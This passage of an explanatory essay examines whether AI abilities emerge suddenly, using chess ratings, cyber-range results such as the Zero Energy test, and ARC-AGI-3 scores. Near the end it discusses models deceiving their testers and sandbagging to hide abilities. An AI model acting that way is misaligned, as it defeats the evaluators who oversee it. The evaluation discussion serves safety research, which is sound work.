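| 1600 | 0.09 | Almost 0 | 0.61 |
| 1800 | 0.24 | Almost 0 | 0.94 |
| 2000 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 2200 | 0.76 | 0.06 | Almost 1 |
| 2400 | 0.91 | 0.39 | Almost 1 |

The rating rises by the same amount at each step. Someone who recorded only runs of ten wins would see no ability up to a rating of 2000 and then a rise to 39% within two steps, while someone who asked only whether the player could ever beat this opponent would put the main change around 1600, long before the first run of ten wins.

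The steepness comes from the measure, not from any special change in the player at either point, and anyone who knows the rating can predict it. If the player keeps gaining 200 points per step, the chance of ten straight wins will be 73% at 2600 and about 91% at 2800. This is Schaeffer and colleagues' argument applied to chess.

The steep part of the curve also shifts with the opponent's rating. Against someone rated 1400, the same player's expected score rises from 0.24 to 0.76 as their own rating rises from 1200 to 1600. A claim that networks learn to "play chess" at a certain size is therefore incomplete without a specified opponent.

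### The rating is a choice too

Elo is itself a transformation of game results, which is a reason not to treat the rating as the real quantity and the win count as a distortion of it. If a player's expected score against an opponent is s, the rating gap between them is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, s/(1 − s). This formula stretches differences in s near 0 and 1, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 adds about as many rating points as a rise from 0.24 to 0.50.

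Without the logarithm, the player's odds at the seven ratings are 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.32, 1, 3.2 and 10. The last step is larger than all the earlier ones combined. The same career can be plotted as a straight line, an S-shaped curve or an exponential curve, and no game result could establish which of them shows the true amount of skill.

Elo is a good scale for forecasting. A gap of 200 points implies the same expected score at every level, so results against one opponent help to predict results against others. Elo can also make progress look regular, as in Jones's experiments with Hex. But the rating isn't what players want, since better odds don't help a player who needs to win a match and still loses it.

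### Thresholds written into the rules

Legal play gives a similar curve. Suppose a network has to make 40 moves in a game and each has the same independent chance of being legal:

| Chance that a move is legal | Chance that all 40 are legal |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 |

The arithmetic is the same as for answers of many tokens, but here the threshold comes from the rules of chess. If one illegal move loses the game, a network whose moves are each legal with probability 0.90 will forfeit almost every game, however strong its legal moves are, so the all-or-nothing score accurately predicts its results.

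Testers can change the rule, though. Kaggle's competition allowed four attempts at each move. If the attempts were independent, a network that chooses a legal move 90% of the time would fail all four only once in 10,000 moves, and it would get through more than 99% of games instead of about 1%. Allowing four attempts would therefore help as much as making illegal moves a thousand times rarer. Real networks would gain less, because a network that plays an illegal move once may well repeat it.

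### When nobody has a rating

Chess has a rating scale because people have recorded millions of games against opponents of known strength. In Barak's hurdle analogy, the rating corresponds to the height of an athlete's jump. For most new tasks, researchers can see only whether a model succeeds, which corresponds to whether the athlete clears the hurdle.

Barak concludes in *Emergent abilities and grokking* that when researchers don't know how to divide a task into steps, they may not know which tasks a model will solve that one with a tenth of the compute can't, even if they can predict the larger model's loss exactly.

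Schaeffer and colleagues allow that human judgement might have thresholds. If people notice or value an ability only once it is reliable, a strict metric reflects something real about the model's usefulness, even if the underlying ability grew smoothly.

The value of a nearly completed task depends on the user, although CSET argues that coming close is worth little more than failing completely. A program with one mistake may save a programmer hours of work, because the programmer can fix it, but it is worthless to someone who wants the model to do the job unsupervised. A model may therefore be useful to a skilled attacker well before it can carry out an attack by itself.

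### Cyber tests with a pass mark

Companies that develop large models use thresholds to decide on safeguards. The highest level in OpenAI's safety framework is "Critical". A model reaches it for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, so finding half the flaws needed for an attack does not count.

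The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures both completed attacks and individual steps in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. The step count therefore showed progress towards a full attack while the completion rate was still zero, though it could not show how hard the remaining steps would be.

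The institute's hardest test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Its designers had left a weak route into earlier test networks for models to find. This time they left none. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the typical times and costs:

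| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The pass rate jumped from zero to 100% of completed runs, the most abrupt change possible. Both Astra models passed every completed run, so the pass rate can't distinguish them, but the newer one took well under half the time and cost well under half as much.

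Both ends of the jump are uncertain. Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. More generally, CSET notes that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

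Passing the test also differs from breaking into a real network. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the test network. A setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. So the result does not show that the models could avoid detection or cause damage on a live network. The institute still calls the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do, and says it supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both.

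Leaving out the planted route made Zero Energy more realistic, but it probably also made progress harder to measure. Evaluators can count the steps a model completes in a 32-step attack, but they have no list of steps to count when it can enter a network in ways nobody planned, which is the difficulty Barak described.

### The same two models on other tests

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on sets of separate hacking challenges:

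| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |

The apparent improvement depends on the test, ranging from none on the elite challenges to a complete change on Zero Energy. On the other tests, the success rate rose to between two and four and a half times its earlier level. These tests average over many challenges of different difficulty, so a model that crosses the threshold on only some of them gets an intermediate score. The difficulty labels are rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

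The AI Security Institute also has a measure that behaves more like a chess rating. The measure is how long a human expert would need for the security tasks that models can complete with a given reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this time was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time at 80% reliability to 4.7 months. Newer models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did better than the projections.

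A measure that rises smoothly can still surprise forecasters if they misjudge how fast it rises. Doubling every eight months makes the tasks models can handle 2.8 times as long after a year, while doubling every 4.7 months makes them almost six times as long. A defender who relied on the slower estimate would have expected two years before models could handle tasks eight times as long, but at the faster rate would have had about 14 months.

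### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the aim by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, introduced the benchmark in March, people could solve all of the games, and the best AI systems scored below 1%. Scores on the standard setup then rose quickly:

| Model | Score |
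|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The GPT-6 Astra score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September. The GPT-6.2 Astra score comes from ARC Prize's November announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

These percentages compare the number of actions a model takes with the number that people need, so a model that solves a game with unnecessary actions loses credit. They are not shares of games won. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, not 100%. Both figures for people can be right, because the 100% describes whether people can solve each game and the 48% describes how efficiently an average person plays.

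Researchers can also miss early progress if they disregard low scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the previous benchmark in the series, says that accuracies below 5% on it are generally not meaningful because they probably come from noise or accidental matches. The best systems at the time scored 3%. Disregarding such scores is a sensible precaution against reading too much into luck, but it also excludes the range in which a new ability would first appear.

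### What changes between releases

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 looks like the curves Wei and colleagues collected, but its horizontal axis lists products instead of measuring scale. GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to OpenAI's cheaper line, so GPT-6 Astra is not its direct successor. Astra may well be larger, but OpenAI could also have changed the training data, the training method and the amount of reasoning, and nobody outside the company can separate these effects.

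The effects of the setup are easier to measure because testers can change it without changing the model. OpenAI found that in the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out each game again from a record of moves and brief notes. The oldest messages were also deleted once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

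GPT-6 Astra gained even more from a setup of this kind:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to none. It also notes that a widely repeated comparison, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol against 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, used a different setup for each model. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its launch coverage.

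The Decoder reports that ARC Prize uses a standard setup, without company-specific settings, so that it can compare models fairly. OpenAI replies that its own settings match how people use the models. The adapted setup is the better guide to what a model could do in practice, because a capable user would choose the settings that work best.

The standard scores still show a large improvement between products. They don't show that size caused it, and four releases are too few to tell how abrupt the change would be if only size differed. The gap of 7.6 points between the two Astra models is smaller than the gap between two reasoning settings of the older model.

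### Whether smooth progress gives enough warning

The computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks the work on metrics should calm fears about sudden dangers. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024), he describes how his five-year-old daughter persuaded her brother to mislead him during hide-and-seek, but whispered so loudly that he heard the plan. Ng expects AI's ability to deceive to grow gradually, so that people will notice it developing and have plenty of time to stop it.

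He illustrates the metric argument with a combination lock that needs ten correct digits. The number of correct digits would rise gradually long before the lock opened. Ng makes a similar point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its victory over the champion Lee Sedol surprised the public but followed years of gradual progress in computer Go.

Ng's conclusion depends, as he says himself, on people continuing to test models and monitor what they can do. The testers also need to know what to measure. Go and chess have ratings, and even there the public was surprised. CSET notes that it is hard to devise a smooth measure in advance for complicated tasks. It gives the example of an experiment by the research organisation RAND, in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks. The model did not seem to help, but there is no obvious continuous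 measure that would predict which future model will.

Gradual progress in deception poses an additional problem, because a model that can deceive its testers may also be able to hide its other abilities. Early, clumsy attempts at deception are a useful warning only if someone is watching for them at the time. Mowshowitz already lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, among his concerns about GPT-6.2 Astra.

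The shape of the curve doesn't determine how much time people have to respond. Schaeffer and colleagues' graphs have model size on the horizontal axis, and a company can increase model size quickly. The RAND trials finished almost a year after GPT-4's release. Zero Energy took five months to build and secure, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

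A model may also cross the threshold that matters before it can succeed reliably. A player rated 1600 has almost no chance of beating the 2000-rated opponent ten times running, but a 61% chance of winning at least one game in ten. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If a model had a 1% chance of breaking into a network, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Alert defenders would lower that chance, since each failure could give the attacker away, but a safety test that measures only whether a model succeeds reliably could still miss the danger.

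The events of 2026 give Ng some support. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level, and it tested its safeguards more heavily. The AI Security Institute also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, and OpenAI released the model with tighter restrictions on high-risk cyber help. Monitoring identified the ability before the public had access to that model, but the margin was small. The institute finished its tests on 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November.

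Some politicians have drawn a stronger conclusion from the metric argument than its originators did. CSET reports that the science committee of the US House of Representatives described the 2022 survey of emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Schaeffer and colleagues had stated that they were not ruling out emergent abilities, and they had not shown that anyone could predict a dangerous one. CSET concludes that unpredictable advances carry more risk because they leave less time to prepare, and this applies whether an ability appears suddenly or improves steadily towards an unknown threshold.
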